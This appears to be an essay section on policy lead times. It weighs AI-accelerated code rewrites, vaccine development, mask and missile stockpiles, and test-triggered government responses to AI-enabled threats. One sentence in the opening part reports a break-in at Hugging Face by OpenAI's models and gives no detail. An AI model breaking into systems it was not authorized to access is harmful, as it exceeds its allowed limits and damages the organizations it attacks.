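AI can greatly shorten some of the defenders' own work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes translating about 535,000 lines of code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two. That implies a compression ratio of 3.4 to 7, though the baseline is one person's estimate.

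Defenders who can use the best closed models have an advantage in rewriting software. In one of CAISI's tests, models rewrite a program in a different language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Even at 80%, someone has to find and fix what no longer works, which is tolerable for a developer's tool but much less so for a hospital's medication system.

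Each of the big rewrites also had a single owner who understood the program and could decide when to switch over. Old industrial software may have thousands of owners, some of whom lack the source code or can't stop their machines for long. Even a rewrite that takes 11 days doesn't help them until somebody installs it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models, so open-weight models also help defenders who have the staff to use them.

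AI is best at the design step of vaccine development, which was already short for COVID-19. Moderna spent two days on its design, so even a perfect AI designer could have saved it no more than that. AI might save far more time against a less familiar virus, where the slow part is finding a stable protein for the immune system to recognize. It would then be doing some of the groundwork that researchers did for coronaviruses between 2003 and 2020. Trial volunteers would still need weeks to develop an immune response, and regulators would still want to watch for side effects.

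Factories gain less from AI. An AI system could help engineers redesign the Stinger's obsolete sensor or plan a new plant, but the sensor would still have to pass its tests and the machine tools would have to arrive. A very good AI adviser might have prevented a fair amount of the delay at the Mesquite shell plant if it had persuaded the Army not to buy unproven machinery, but it is hard to know how much.

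AI shortens the attackers' work too. Anthropic says that a shortage of experts used to be the main limit on working out a flaw from its published fix, and that frontier models have largely removed that limit. A defender who programs ten times faster but installs fixes no faster may lose ground to an attacker who has nothing to install.

### Buying months in advance

If a defense doesn't fit into the buffer, some of the work has to happen before the buffer starts. The best-known attempt to do this for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 took up in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Britain authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published, so meeting the goal would save about seven and a half months. In the 9-month example, a defense that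 was accepted in month 4 and took 100 days would arrive with more than a month to spare.

The two doses and the required observation in the 2020 trials took about 84 days for each volunteer, which leaves about 16 of the mission's 100 days to design the vaccine, make it, recruit all the volunteers and review the results. The mission can therefore succeed only if regulators accept a different kind of evidence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, wants to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand and work out which immune responses predict protection. A new vaccine might then need only a small trial that measures those responses.

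CEPI estimated that its plan for 2022–2026 would cost $3.5 billion, about a ninth of what the United States spent on mRNA Covid-19 vaccines. That looks like a bargain for a virus from a family that researchers have prepared for, but the plan would do less against one from an unfamiliar family. The 100-day target covers only the first doses, and recent American cuts to mRNA vaccine work make it harder to reach.

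Masks are a more certain purchase. A full stockpile would have removed a wait of roughly four months in 2020. If a respirator costs a dollar and lasts five years in storage, it would cost $700 million a year to maintain a stockpile of 3.5 billion, the number the health department thought a severe pandemic might require. Respirators also work against most airborne germs, so buyers don't have to predict which one will spread.

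Keeping a missile production line open costs more than it first appears. The 2022 Stinger contract works out at about $480,000 a missile. If the Army had bought 100 a year at that price to keep workers and suppliers in practice, it would have spent about $865 million over the 18 years in which it bought none. That is more than the rush order cost, although the Army would also have owned 1,800 extra missiles. The 2022 price included some of the cost of restarting production, so the actual total might have been lower.

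Even with an open production line, missiles ordered at the start of a 5-month window won't arrive before it ends, because advanced missiles take 25 to 51 months to make. The government will receive only missiles it ordered years earlier. Five months of PAC-3 production is about 250 interceptors, roughly a fifth of what American forces used in the war with Iran. Officials therefore need to already own any missiles they expect to need during the window.

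The proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network would prepare ordinary companies to make military goods in an emergency. It resembles the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies in return for peacetime government business. The network's proposed funding of $131 million, which Wanek considers too little, is just over a quarter of what the Mesquite plant cost. Experience from the Second World War suggests that such a network might save perhaps a year where a company has had a trial contract, as Winchester had, and six to twelve months where it already has its machine tools.

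Cutting a year from a three-year programme still leaves two years, far longer than the buffer. The network would be more useful for simple products similar to those civilian factories already make, such as cheap drones or masks. It would also need regular small orders, because a car-parts company that has only signed an agreement is probably no better prepared than Emergent's reserve vaccine plant was.

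### Responses that start at a test result

A pre-authorized trigger can work without further debate only if it names the test, the result that counts, the official responsible and the money that becomes available. It removes most of the decision lag, which was seven weeks for the American mask order and 37 months for the mine-resistant trucks. It requires little before the result arrives, apart from keeping the money in reserve.

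The difficulty is that false alarms raise the cost of responding. Suppose one suspected threat in ten is real, and a test catches 90% of the real ones but also reacts to 10% of the others. Out of 100 suspected threats, the test would go off 18 times, and nine of those would be false alarms. If each response cost $100 million, the total would be $200 million for each real threat detected. That may be acceptable when the response is patching a government's computers but unreasonable when it is closing an industry.

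It would help to respond in steps. After a first positive test, the government could pay for staff and for parts that take months to deliver. It could place the main order after a second positive test by a different organization. If the second test is negative, the government loses only the first payment. The step that a legislature would find hardest to reverse could still wait for a vote.

A trigger attached only to closed American models would miss some threats. GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym when Z.ai introduced it, so a test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have given no early warning of that level of skill. The White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web. AISI and CAISI already test both open and closed models, so the main gap is the authority to act on the results.

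### Preparing for the wrong threat

The usual objection to this spending is that the money may go to a danger that never arrives. The planners of Emergent's plant prepared to make 50 million doses of flu vaccine, but then faced a coronavirus. In an extreme case, a country could stockpile supplies for ten threats and then face one it hadn't prepared for.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer measures that help wherever the danger comes from, and such measures often save more time on average. If ten threats are equally likely, a measure that saves 12 months against only one of them saves an average of 1.2 months. Spending the same budget on a measure that saves 3 months against any of the ten saves an average of 3 months.

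The average time saved can be misleading when there is a deadline, though. If each of the ten defenses would otherwise be 6 months late, saving 3 months on each still leaves them all late, while the specialized programme gets one ready in time. The general measure may be the better choice for a pandemic, because even a late vaccine saves many lives. But a late repair to a power grid may be worth very little if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

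General measures are also harder politically. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which means persuading many owners and paying for most of their testing. A single vaccine contract is easier to sign, and a rule for a few AI companies is easier still. That probably explains part of the appeal of restrictions, even to officials who know that restrictions last only months.
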